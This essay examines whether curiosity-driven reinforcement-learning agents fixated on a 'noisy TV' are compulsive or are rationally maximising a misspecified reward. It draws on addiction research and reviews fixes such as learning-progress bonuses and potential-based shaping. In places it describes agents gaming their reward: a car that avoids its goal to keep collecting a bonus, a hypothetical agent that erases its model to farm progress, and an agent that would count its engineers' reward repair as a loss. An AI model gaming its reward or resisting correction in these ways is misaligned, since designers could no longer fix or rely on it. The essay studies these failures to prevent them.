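An agent that changes channels forever and neglects its task looks a lot like an addict, whether it wants knowledge, surprise or the bonus signal. But it may be collecting more reward than it could in any other way. If so, it is pursuing its desire rationally, and the problem is how the engineers specified that desire.

### Signs of compulsion

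An addict's desire is very hard, but not usually impossible, to resist. William James quoted a drinker who said he could not keep away from a keg of rum even if a cannon were constantly firing between him and it. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, doubt that addicts behave like this. They think an addict would go around the cannon fire or wait for a lull, just as smokers on a plane wait until it lands. Airline pilots who will lose their jobs if they fail a random drug test are remarkably good at giving up.

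An addict's desire for a drug seems unusual because it survives things that would normally end it. He can know that he will lose his family and his job if he takes the drug, expect no pleasure from it, and still want it. *Recalcitrant desires in addiction* (2024) also argues that this persistence matters more than the strength of the desire.

These accounts suggest three signs of compulsion. The agent persists despite downsides it knows about, its behaviour conflicts with something else it values, and it doesn't respond to incentives that would change most other agents' behaviour. No one sign is enough, since a mountaineer also persists despite known downsides. Science Trends' *Is Addictive Behavior Compulsive?* argues that the word "compulsion" explains nothing if it only means irrational behaviour that harms the agent.

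Insensitivity to incentives can be misleading too. In early experiments, rats with unlimited access to cocaine pressed a lever for it instead of eating or drinking, and 90 per cent of them died within three weeks. Pickard (2024) points out in *Craving for drugs* that these rats lived alone in bare chambers with nothing better to do. When Serge Ahmed gave rats a second lever that delivered sweet water, 90 per cent chose the water over the drug. This held even for rats with a long history of taking the drug, and when the water required more presses.

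Once a curious agent has fully explored a maze, its model can predict every room. The agent's fixation on the television there may show only that the maze offers little else.

### Wanting and liking

Addicts often want a drug they no longer enjoy. According to Berridge and Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, this is possible because different brain circuits produce wanting and liking. Wanting depends on large, robust systems that use dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that don't need it.

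Much of the evidence comes from rats, whose faces show whether they like a taste. Rats that had lost 98 per cent of the dopamine neurons in two brain regions would have starved had researchers not put food directly into their stomachs. They still showed normal signs of pleasure when they tasted sweet food.

Cindy Wyvell made rats want sugar more without making them like it more. She taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a sound with free sugar. She then raised dopamine levels in some of them by injecting amphetamine into their brains. These rats showed no more pleasure in the sugar than the others, and they pressed the lever no more often in silence. When they heard the sound, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50 per cent more than undrugged rats that heard it. The effect ended when the sound stopped. Holton and Berridge argue that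 a change in what the rats expected from the sugar can't easily explain this, because the rats had learned nothing new about it.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) restate their 1993 theory that some people's dopamine systems become sensitised, so that they want drugs more without liking them more.

In a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward it receives is the closest thing to liking, and the value it expects is the closest thing to wanting. When the agent watches a noisy TV, the two match once its estimates have settled. If someone freezes the picture, they differ for a while, but only because the agent's estimate is out of date. In Wyvell's rats, by contrast, wanting increased without any such error.

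A drug like cocaine acts directly on the dopamine system, whereas gambling works only through the ordinary rewards of the game. Holton and Berridge think gambling can still produce cravings that outlast the pleasure. The noisy TV is closer to a slot machine than to cocaine, because the program calculates the curiosity bonus in the usual way.

### When watching is the best policy

The other reading is that the agent does whatever brings it the most reward. Sripada illustrates this with an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It can choose grapes only by accident or out of ignorance. An agent whose reward function favours a noisy TV over its task would likewise choose the TV.

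Whether the reward function favours the television depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the distance to the goal. Suppose an agent stands beside a noisy TV, 20 steps from a goal. The walk earns nothing, and reaching the goal brings a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, going to the goal is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If each press of the television's button brings a bonus of 0.01 after weighting, watching for ever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1.0, so watching is the best policy.

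If the weighted bonus is b per press, watching beats walking whenever

b/(1 − γ) > γ²⁰, or b > (1 − γ)γ²⁰.

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0082. The agent can't do better by watching for a while and then leaving. If it presses the button n times before it sets off, its return is

(1 − γⁿ) · b/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · γ²⁰,

which is a weighted average of watching for ever and leaving at once. An average can't exceed the larger of the two, so the best policy is always one or the other, as long as the bonus stays the same.

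An agent that follows the best policy responds to incentives. If the engineers raise the task reward from 1 to 1.25, walking to the goal is worth 1.02 and the agent should leave. It should also leave if reaching the goal returns it to the start instead of ending the episode. It could then collect the task reward repeatedly, which is worth about 4.3, and the threshold would rise to 0.043. Burda and colleagues made a similar change when they trained agents on curiosity alone. They removed the signal that an episode had ended, so the agent treated losing a life in a game as just another transition.

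Economists who treat addiction as rational choice, most influentially Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, often explain it by steep discounting. The addict cares so much more about the near future than the distant future that avoiding withdrawal today outweighs years of better health. Steep discounting can also keep an agent at the television, but so can very shallow discounting.

| Discount factor | Walking to the goal | Watching for ever at 0.01 per press | Better policy |
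|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Watch |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Walk |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.20 | Walk |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.0 | Watch |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 10 | Watch |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent watches the television because the goal is too far away to count for much. It still watches at 0.999, because the goal gives a reward only once while the television gives rewards indefinitely. Giving more weight to future rewards makes this agent's fixation harder to break, though it would help most addicts.

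Holton and Berridge object that rational-choice accounts of addiction can't explain relapse. People who have been through withdrawal no longer have to fear it, and they know better than anyone what addiction is like. Yet they are much more likely to take up drugs than people who never took them, usually after encountering something they associate with the drug. The agent in the example has no such history. It stays because staying brings more reward, and it would make the same choice again with full information.

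### The same behaviour below the threshold

If the engineers halve the bonus to 0.005, watching forever is worth 0.5, while walking to the goal is still worth 0.82. An agent that keeps pressing the button then gives up about 0.32, which is a mistake by the standard of its own total reward. Yet a recording of this agent could look exactly like a recording of the agent that gets 0.01.

The agent most likely makes this mistake because it has never found the goal. If it had an even chance of choosing correctly at each step, it would get all 20 steps right about once in a million attempts. Even after it has found the goal, a policy that almost always presses the button gives the learning algorithm few examples of anything else. These are failures of exploration and learning. Persisting does leave the agent worse off, but the agent doesn't know that, so it is more like someone who stays in a bad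 job without having heard of a better one.

The agents that eventually reached the goal in the 2018 maze may have been below the threshold and slow to learn. Burda and colleagues do not report the discount factor or the bonus weight they used in the maze, so we can't work out whether watching the TV was ever the agents' best policy.

The agent above the threshold is not necessarily rational, because its behaviour could be a habit. Pickard distinguishes habit, which a stimulus triggers directly, from goal-directed behaviour, which depends on a belief about the outcome and a desire for it. In one field experiment, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale. Habits still form in response to reward, so a habit can be the best policy even if no one chose it for that reason.

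A standard curious agent would probably fail the test for goal-directed behaviour. If engineers switched off its learning and froze the picture, it would keep pressing the button indefinitely, because its policy does not depend on what pressing it now does. "Rational" therefore describes how well the policy fits the reward function, not how the agent reasons. An agent would be rational in the fuller sense if it planned with a model of its environment and worked out that watching was worth 1.0 and walking 0.82.

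### Compulsion needs a second standard

Neither agent in the example is compulsive, because a compulsive agent must have a second standard by which it would be better to stop. An addict who wants the drug and also wants to keep his job has such a standard. An agent that learns from one summed reward has only the sum. At a bonus of 0.01, watching the television gives the larger sum, and the agent has no other standard by which pursuing the goal would be better.

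Gary Watson proposed that a desire would be irresistible if someone tried their hardest to resist it and failed. He doubts that any desire could meet this test, since a person who has the desire never resists it wholeheartedly. Pickard replies that the test can't be applied to rats, which don't try to resist their desires. She suggests that an irresistible desire in rats would be one that explains their behaviour and always prevails.

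An agent with one summed reward is supposed to choose the option with the higher value every time. So even if the desire for the bonus always wins above the threshold, that doesn't show compulsion. At a bonus of 0.005, a well-trained agent walks to the goal every time, and nobody would call that compulsive.

One could also reply that an outside force can compel someone who has no inner conflict. Science Trends mentions Aristotle's comparison with a person carried off by a strong wind, who contributes nothing to the movement. The television doesn't move the agent this way, because the agent's own policy selects each press and would select something else if the rewards were different.

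Engineers could give an agent a possible second standard by training one value function on the bonus and another on the task reward. At a bonus of 0.01, the bonus estimate would be 1.0 for watching and 0 for walking, while the task estimate would be 0 for watching and 0.82 for walking, so the two would favour different actions. But if the program just adds the estimates, it makes the same choices as a program that stores only the totals. A family that buys a cheaper house with a smaller garden also has two considerations that favour different options, and the low price doesn't compel them.

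The conflict looks more like compulsion if something overrides the agent's usual way of settling it. Suppose the bonus is 0.005 and the agent's estimates are accurate, but the program doubles the value of pressing the button whenever the television is in view. Pressing then counts as 1.0, so the agent watches even though its stored estimates are 0.82 for the goal and 0.5 for pressing. If the television were out of sight, it would walk to the goal. Even after reaching the goal many times, it would relapse and stop at the next television it saw.

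This agent resembles Wyvell's rats, because a cue makes it want something more strongly than its estimates support. More experience wouldn't change this, because its estimates are already right. It persists even though its program has calculated what it loses by persisting, so it is a much better candidate for compulsion than the standard agent.

### Resistance and endorsement

Many people would still hesitate to call this agent compulsive, because it doesn't struggle. Holton and Berridge think human addiction involves two systems, one that produces desires and another that controls which of them a person acts on. Self-control takes effort, and stress and fatigue weaken it. An addict's behavior therefore depends on more than which desire is strongest.

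Suppose engineers add a controller that can block the button for a small reward penalty. If they train it on the summed reward, it will never block the button when the bonus is 0.01, because doing so would lower the return from 1.0 to below 0.82. To resist the television, the controller has to use a different objective, such as the task reward alone. If it could only act a limited number of times, the agent would sometimes walk away and sometimes give in, much as people do.

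Resistance may still not be enough for compulsion. A lorry with a speed limiter has one part that drives it faster and another that holds it back, but it doesn't speed compulsively. Compulsion seems to require endorsement as well. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has taken a side in the conflict, so when she lights one she acts against herself and not just against one of her parts.

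It's unclear what would count as endorsement in a program, but planning ahead might be good evidence of it. An agent that closed the door to the television room before it could see the screen, and gave something up to do so, would be protecting its task from its own later choices. The standard agent would have no reason to close the door. If the bonus is above the threshold, closing the door loses reward, and if the bonus is below it, a well-trained agent can walk past the television anyway.

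This kind of evidence is also useful in human cases. According to a comment on University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), the liberal account of addiction treats addictive desires as strong but ordinary appetites, and we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. If some addicts don't, they have no second standard, and their drug use is not compulsive in the sense described here. But many addicts make plans to avoid the drug, which suggests they value something else more.

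An addiction might also compel someone through the pain of withdrawal. *Torturous Withdrawal* argues that this emotional pain compels much addictive behaviour. The standard agent has no equivalent of this pain, because its bonus falls to zero when it leaves the television and never becomes a penalty. Engineers could add a penalty for leaving, but if the agent sums all its rewards into one, the penalty would only make watching the better policy over a wider range of bonuses.

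### Whose standard makes the desire misspecified

Calling the agent's desire misspecified also requires a standard, and the obvious one is what the designers wanted. In the example, they wanted the agent to reach the goal, so a bonus of 0.01 is a mistake and a bonus of 0.005 is not. Real designers' intended trade-off is harder to identify. Burda and colleagues did not tune the bonus's weight in their Atari runs, and they left finding the best combination of the two rewards to future work. The designers may therefore have no view about how much surprise would make up for missing the goal.

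Lowering the weight also only partly fixes the fault. At 0.005 the agent still gets a bonus for noise it can't learn from, and would still choose the television over an empty room. The smaller bonus also helps less with exploration.

A desire could instead be misspecified by the standard of the process that selected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau on which a desire has the biological function of bringing about its own satisfaction. If past selection determines that function, we can say when a desire or the system behind it fails to perform it. Holton and Berridge make this kind of claim about drugs, which they think cause a normally rational system for forming desires to malfunction. They call the result as clear a case of an irrational desire as we are likely to find.

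The noisy TV causes no such malfunction, because the learning algorithm treats the bonus from the television exactly as it treats the bonus from a new room. If engineers kept the curiosity bonus because it raised game scores, then it served its purpose in the games but not in the maze with the television. By this standard, the desire suits some environments and not others, and the agent is not irrational for having it.

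A fault is hardest to find by the agent's own standard. A person can decide that she wants the wrong things because she has other desires and beliefs to judge them by, but an agent with one summed reward has nothing else to judge that sum by. If the agent could plan, and learned that its engineers were about to cut the bonus from 0.01 to 0.005, it would count the repair as a loss, because it would expect to walk to the goal afterwards, which is worth 0.82 by its present standard instead of 1.0.

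## What learning-progress bonuses change about what is wanted

Reducing the weight of a curiosity bonus weakens exploration as well as the fixation, so a better repair would remove the bonus for noise and leave the rest. Some researchers have tried to do this by rewarding the agent when its model improves. Others still reward the agent for its model's errors, but exclude the part of the error that no amount of experience could remove. Either change to the reward function may also change what the agent wants.

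### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber built a program of the first kind in 1991, and *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) explains how it dealt with noise. One network predicted the agent's observations, and a second network learned to predict how much training would change the first. Noise gave the first network wildly varying targets, but these hardly changed its settings in the long run. The second network learned this, and the controller's reward depended on the long-term change that the second network predicted. A 1995 version measured the change as information gain, the relative entropy between the model's probabilities before and after an observation.

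Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later classified motivations of this sort for robots. According to *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, their class of "knowledge-based" systems includes a robot whose reward is proportional to the improvement in its predictions. The survey also says that such a robot aims to minimise its prediction errors, but that is a different aim, since a robot could minimise its errors by staying in the dark. *Curiosity-based learning in infants* credits Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner with suggesting that a drive to maximise learning progress could underlie curiosity.

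In the corridor from the earlier example, surprise falls from 4 bits to 2, then to 1 and 0.5, so the first three walks bring 2, 1 and 0.5 bits of progress. A coin that the agent already knows is fair brings none, but the agent can learn from a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the first flip has 1 bit of surprise. An agent that knew the bias would expect 0.72 bits, averaged over all the biases the coin might have. The agent can therefore expect to learn the difference, 0.28 bits, about the bias from the first flip. It learns less from later flips, with the nth flip giving about 0.72/n bits for large n.

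| Walk or flip | Corridor: progress | Fair coin: progress | Unknown coin: information | Unknown coin: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The last two columns differ because information gain measures what the agent learns about the bias, while progress measures how much better it predicts the next flip. After one head, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, which lowers the expected surprise of the next flip from 1 bit to 0.92. Its total expected progress can't exceed 0.28 bits, however long it keeps flipping. Total information gain has no limit, but it grows slowly, reaching only about 4.4 bits after 1,000 flips.

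Suppose the agent's world contained only the corridor and the unknown coin, and it always chose whichever offered more progress. Progress in the corridor halves with each walk, while progress at the coin falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of flips, which is eventually much slower. By its 1,000th flip, the agent would have walked the corridor only about 22 times. A recording of its behavior would look just like fixation. But each flip would then bring less than a millionth of a bit of progress, so adding almost any other reward would draw the agent away.

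### Rewarding only the error that learning could remove

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the prediction-error bonus and subtracted an estimate of the noise. Their network makes two predictions for each part of the next observation, a best guess and a variance, which is how far it expects that guess to miss. Training lets the network excuse a large error by predicting a high variance, but it also adds a penalty for the variance itself, so predicting a high variance everywhere doesn't help. The bonus is the average, over all parts of the observation, of

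(x′ − x̂′)² − ησ̂²,

where x̂′ is the guess, σ̂² is the predicted variance and η sets how much of it to subtract.

Suppose the coin-flip screen turns either black (0) or white (1). The best guess is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. A well-trained network also predicts a variance of 0.25, so the bonus is zero when η is 1. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, however, the researchers set η to 2 and allowed negative bonuses. The coin-flip screen would then give −0.25 per press, so an agent should actively avoid it, not just lose interest in it.

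With a television in those two games, the corrected agents did much better than agents with random network distillation, inverse-dynamics features or uncorrected pixel errors. Without the television, agents with random network distillation or inverse-dynamics features did better than the corrected agents. In *Bank Heist*, where an agent had become trapped resetting the banks, the corrected agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the method may not subtract exactly the error that comes from noise. The variance estimates are also less reliable in unfamiliar territory, which a curious agent is meant to explore.

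*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating the noise, and illustrates its idea with a bet on a die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die landed on a number from one to five, which fully explains the loss to anyone who knows the rules. The person has nothing to learn from further bets, even though the next one will be just as unpredictable.

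Their program therefore measures how well the agent can reconstruct an outcome with the help of hindsight. One network sees the whole transition and produces a summary, z. A second network is trained to reconstruct the outcome from the starting state, the action and z. If z could contain anything, it could copy the outcome, and the reconstruction would always succeed. The bonus therefore includes both the reconstruction error and a measure of how much z depends on the starting state and the action, and training is designed to reduce both.

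At the coin-flip screen, z can record which way the coin landed, so the reconstruction is perfect. In a corridor, what lies round the corner depends on where the agent is, so z can't supply it without raising the second part of the bonus, and the agent's model has to learn it. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weighting of the two parts, the bonus is never smaller than the relative entropy between the true outcomes and the model's predictions. The bonus also falls to zero once the networks reach their best settings, provided they can represent the environment.

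Jarrett and colleagues added the method to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity program, and tested both versions in a small maze. When doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, the original agent got stuck doing nothing, while the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise. They also tested both agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", a standard way of making Atari games less predictable. With the bonus as the only reward, the original agent made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. The hindsight agent also scored far higher in *Bank Heist*. The researchers treat this as a sign of exploration, although the trap in that game also raises the score. Each of these tests used three runs.

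Noise subtraction and hindsight both reward what the agent has yet to learn, whereas a progress bonus rewards what it has just learned. If engineers froze an untrained model, an ideal noise-corrected bonus would still give 4 bits for every walk down the corridor, because the error could be removed in principle, while a progress bonus would give nothing, because the model would never improve. So an agent with the first kind of bonus seems to want ignorance that it could remove, whether or not it ever does.

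### Learning Progress Monitoring

A program that rewards progress has to know how large the model's error was before its last update. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces a method for this called Learning Progress Monitoring, which uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The error model predicts how badly the previous version of the dynamics model would have done in the same situation. The bonus is

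r = g(o, a) − ε,

where ε is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error and g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the same quantity before the update. If the error model expects a squared error of 0.04 and the current model's error is 0.02, the bonus is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

The program could instead store the old model and run it again, but a single comparison can be negative even when the data were informative. The error model smooths this out by learning an average. At a television, errors still vary from one picture to the next, so a single bonus may be positive or negative, but the bonuses should cancel out over many pictures once the error model has learned the average error.

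Because the bonus is based on the logarithm of the squared error, halving that error in a corridor gives a bonus of 0.69, however small the error already is. If the error halved on every visit, the agent would always have an incentive to improve predictions that were already almost perfect. In practice, errors eventually stop shrinking. In a test with handwritten digits, the bonus approached zero after about 150 training steps, both for a digit that stayed the same and for one that changed at random. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' bonus took about 400 steps in the same test and was larger for the random digits until then.

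The larger tests used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another, standing idle brought up a random photograph. Averaged over ten runs, agents with the progress bonus visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any other method. The paper says its method also came first without noise, but its chart shows EDT first, with about 1,276 places. EDT rewards states unlike those seen earlier in the episode. The progress bonus averaged 1,347.6 places across the three versions, which implies about 1,269 in the maze without noise, so the two methods were nearly level.

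The gap was wider in a task where a car moves in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics error | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

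Progress was the best of the seven methods when there was noise, but four others beat it when there was none. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version was also small compared with the variation between its five runs.

In Atari games where agents received both task reward and a bonus, the learning-progress method came first in four of six comparisons. Adding noise lowered its score by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in the ordinary version of *Space Invaders*, but its score fell to zero with noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the progress bonus rose sharply when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps, and the agent began to score at about the same time. Random network distillation needed about 50 million steps to do the same.

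### What the theorem proves

If this bonus closely tracked information gain, an agent that sought it would come close to seeking information. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that a larger bonus always goes with a larger gain, but its main theorem proves only that the bonus is at least as large as the information gain divided by a constant, c. Given a further condition on how the data depend on the model's settings, the theorem also shows that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

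Under these results, the bonus can still be larger for the less informative of two observations, as in the following example, which meets all the theorem's assumptions. Let c be 1, with all quantities in bits. The agent is considering two hypotheses and gives the first a probability of 90 per cent. One observation favours the first hypothesis by a factor of about a million (2²⁰). The theorem's formula gives a bonus of 2, but the agent gains only 0.15 bits of information because it was already fairly sure of that hypothesis. Another observation favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 4. This gives a smaller bonus, 1.8, but a larger information gain, 0.24 bits.

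The matching zeros still matter most at a noisy TV, because they mean the agent gets no bonus where it learns nothing. But the theorem is about an idealised bonus, which averages the error over everything the agent thought possible before seeing the data, whereas the actual error model estimates the error of one earlier network from recent experience. The theorem also assumes that all noise follows the same bell curve. The experiments, which measured exploration and scores rather than information, are therefore better evidence of the program's resistance to noise than the theorem is.

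### Whether the repair reveals a desire or replaces it

On one view, replacing a surprise bonus with a learning-progress bonus doesn't change what the agent wants. A prospector who learns a test for pyrite throws away most of his stones and digs somewhere else, but he still wants gold. Schmidhuber at first rewarded error only as a sign of improvement to come. The repaired agent also does much of what the old one did. In the corridor, progress is exactly half of surprise on every walk, so the two bonuses differ there only in scale. If they differ in more than scale only where surprise no longer leads to learning, we could say that the repair reveals what the agent wanted all along.

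But the match in the corridor depends on how fast the agent learns. Suppose a second corridor also starts at 4 bits, but its surprise falls by only 1 per cent with each walk. After one walk down each, the old bonus is larger for the slow corridor (3.96 bits against 2), while the progress bonus is larger for the fast one (1 bit against about 0.04). Neither corridor contains noise, and the agent could eventually learn both completely, so the old agent was pursuing something other than progress even without a television.

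The prospector also uses the test to learn about something he already cares about. A standard curious agent leaves the television only after engineers subtract the noise from its reward, because information alone wouldn't make it leave. An agent that planned by the old reward would count this change as a loss, whereas the prospector would gladly pay for his test.

The repair would be more like the test for an agent of the kind de Font-Reaulx describes, which treats reward as evidence of a hidden value. If such an agent already believed that the value lay in learning, it could welcome a bonus without the noise as better evidence. The standard agent has nothing comparable that stays the same when its reward changes, so the repair replaces one desire with another, if the agent had a desire at all.

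Both descriptions would be wrong if the old agent's desire was indeterminate. If nothing in its training distinguished surprise from progress, the repair would only make its desire definite. This is plausible for an agent that has only known corridors like the first one. It is less plausible for one that has also walked slow corridors, because its training rewarded it for going back to them when it could have learned faster elsewhere.

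### Wanting progress without wanting knowledge

Even a perfect progress bonus would only make the agent want to gain knowledge, not to have it. Schmidhuber describes learning to juggle three balls in front of a mirror and noticing an "idiotic grin" on his face whenever he managed to keep them up for longer. In his theory, the grin comes from improving and should fade once he has mastered the skill. Similarly, an agent that seeks progress gets no further reward from knowing the corridor once it has learned it, so it would have no reason to give up even a small reward to keep that knowledge unless the knowledge helped with something else.

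The agent might even earn more by losing what it has learned. Suppose the bonus counts gains and ignores losses, and the agent can erase its model in one step. If it alternates between walking the corridor and erasing what it learned, it gets 2 bits of progress every other step, for a return of about 100 bits with a discount factor of 0.99. If it never erases anything, its return from the corridor is about 4 bits. An agent that wanted to know its way around would refuse to erase its model.

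The bonus could also count losses, so that erasing the model subtracts the 2 bits gained by walking the corridor. The cycle then brings no net reward, apart from a small effect of discounting.

| Average bonus per step | Error | Error without noise | Progress, gains only | Progress, gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking with a frozen, untrained model | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
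| Walking and erasing in turn | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An agent may not need an eraser, since ordinary forgetting can have the same effect. *Never Forget* (2019) plotted the bonus at each place an agent had reached in a game. With Pathak and colleagues' bonus, paths the agent had already explored suddenly became rewarding again in later episodes, and the agent went back to them. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) points out that curiosity bonuses rely on the assumption that the reward for visiting a place only ever falls, and that forgetting violates this assumption.

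In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained an agent to cross a grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, then trained it on an empty grid until its success rate on the first grid fell to 10 per cent. They repeated this, and the agent forgot and relearned the crossing every time. In some runs it took longer to forget with each round, but in others the cycle stayed regular. None of these three studies used a progress bonus, but they suggest that an agent rewarded only for gains could keep earning reward by neglecting what it had learned and then relearning it.

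Learning Progress Monitoring can give negative bonuses, so it might discourage an agent from returning to places its dynamics model has forgotten. If the dynamics model forgot a corridor while the agent was elsewhere, its error when the agent returned should be higher than the error model predicted, so the first bonus would be negative. But the error model trains on recent experience, which in the maze meant the last 100 steps, so it may have forgotten the corridor too.

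A progress-seeker can also get stuck on things that are learnable but pointless. Suppose an agent walks down an endless hallway of doors, each painted at random in one of eight colours and never repainted. Each door brings 3 bits of surprise when the agent first sees it and none afterwards, so the agent makes 3 bits of progress per door forever, as much as the surprise-seeker got from an eight-channel television. Unlike the surprise-seeker, it learns something each time. That might satisfy a person who wanted any knowledge at all, but someone who wanted to understand how the world works would soon leave.

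Schmidhuber's theory would also make the agent leave, because it measures progress by compression. His example is Newton's law of gravity, a formula that shortens the description of many falling objects. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain that a full measure of compression has to count the length of both the model and the data it leaves unexplained. Storing a list of random door colours lengthens the model by about as much as it shortens the unexplained data, so there is no progress. But if the colours followed a new pattern on every floor, the agent could keep compressing them forever, even though the patterns might be as useless as the random colours.

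A progress-seeker may also give up too early. Someone who wants to understand the digits of π might study them for years without predicting a single one, and then discover a formula. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove, for an abstract model of learning, that expected further progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible is therefore usually sensible to move on after a long stretch without progress. But an agent that wanted to know about π in particular would have a reason to stay, and a progress-seeker would not.

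### A bonus that cancels out

Knowing the colours of doors has no value to an agent whose task is to reach an exit. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the extra task reward that an ideal agent could expect to earn because of what it has observed. By this measure, any information an agent gets from watching a television is worthless if it doesn't help with the task. Computing the value exactly is rarely practical, so the paper describes a kind of bonus that can encourage exploration without giving the agent a lasting incentive to do anything except its task.

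The method is called potential-based shaping. Engineers choose a potential, φ(h), which assigns a number to the agent's whole history of observations, h. The number could measure how much the agent has learned. The bonus at step t is then

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

The agent gets a reward when its potential rises and a small penalty at every step for having a high potential. If the potential is bounded, the discounted bonuses over an infinite future sum to −φ(h₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it does.

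For example, let the potential be the total progress the agent has made in the corridor, starting from zero. The first walk earns 0.99 × 2 − 0, or 1.98 bits. If the agent then stands still, it receives 0.99 × 2 − 2, or −0.02 bits, at every later step. The discounted sum of these losses is 1.98 bits, which exactly cancels the initial bonus. The bonus would also cancel out if the agent kept walking, went to the television or erased its model.

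Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form are the only ones guaranteed to leave the best way of learning and acting unchanged, whatever the task. A second theorem applies to ordinary training, in which the agent improves its policy over many episodes. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls, the policy that maximises the sum of task reward and bonus eventually becomes nearly optimal for the task.

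They also outline how to convert Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus using two potentials. One is the prediction error of a fixed model, which leads the agent towards unfamiliar places. The other is the highest accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching television can't raise that accuracy for ever, and the agent gets no second reward for relearning something it forgot, because only a new high raises the potential.

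Their experiments with trained agents used other tasks. In one, a car has to reverse up one side of a valley to build up enough speed to climb the other, and it loses a point for every step. When the agent received a bonus for being far from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. The researchers then used a smoothed record of the furthest distance the car had ever reached as the potential. With this bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did with no bonus.

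It is hard to say that an agent with such a bonus wants to learn. If desires are dispositions to act, its settled behaviour is no evidence of a desire for progress, since a fully trained agent would do equally well without the bonus. On the reward theory, the agent might still desire progress, because the bonus enters its learning signal and shapes what it tries early in training, even though it would not give up anything for progress once trained.

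If the task reward were removed, an ordinary curious agent would still prefer the coin-flip screen to an empty room. For an agent with only a shaped bonus, every course of action would have the same return. It might explore for a while, because it is rewarded for new progress immediately and penalized later. But once its value estimates were accurate, they would give it no reason to prefer the corridor, the television or standing still.

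## What people do when faced with a source of noise

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people search for money in an environment with a large random region that contained no reward. People kept returning to the region, including some who had nothing better left to find. Researchers have long believed that people leave a noisy TV by themselves, whereas engineers have to change a curious agent's reward to make it leave.

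### A search with a random region

Participants saw one image at a time with three grey discs below it, and each click on a disc brought up the next image. They searched for any of three goal images, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Finding one ended an episode, and after five episodes they received the total. They knew what the goals looked like, but not how many other images there were or how the clicks connected them.

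The environment had 61 images, or states. Six of them formed a route to the goals. At each of the six, one disc led a step forward and another led to one of two trap images, which led only back to the start of the route. The third disc usually did nothing, but at the fourth image it led into a region of 50 images. In that region, one disc always led back to the fourth image, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. Someone who knew the route could reach a goal in five or six clicks or wander among the 50 images for as long as they liked.

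The researchers set up the last step of the route so that each participant would find the same goal every time. The chance of reaching either of the other two goals was about one in 100 million. Some people therefore always found 2 francs, others 3 and others 4. Those who found 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking, because finding the 4-franc goal in the second episode and returning to it would have earned them 8 francs more. Those who found 4 francs knew no other goal was worth more.

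The researchers analysed data from 57 of the 63 participants, with 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group. They excluded two people who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks after the first episode, which they treated as a sign of inattention. Three of these four were in the 4-franc group. They may have been clicking carelessly, but anyone completely fixated on the random region would also have met this criterion, so the analysis may leave out the most extreme cases.

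### How long people stayed

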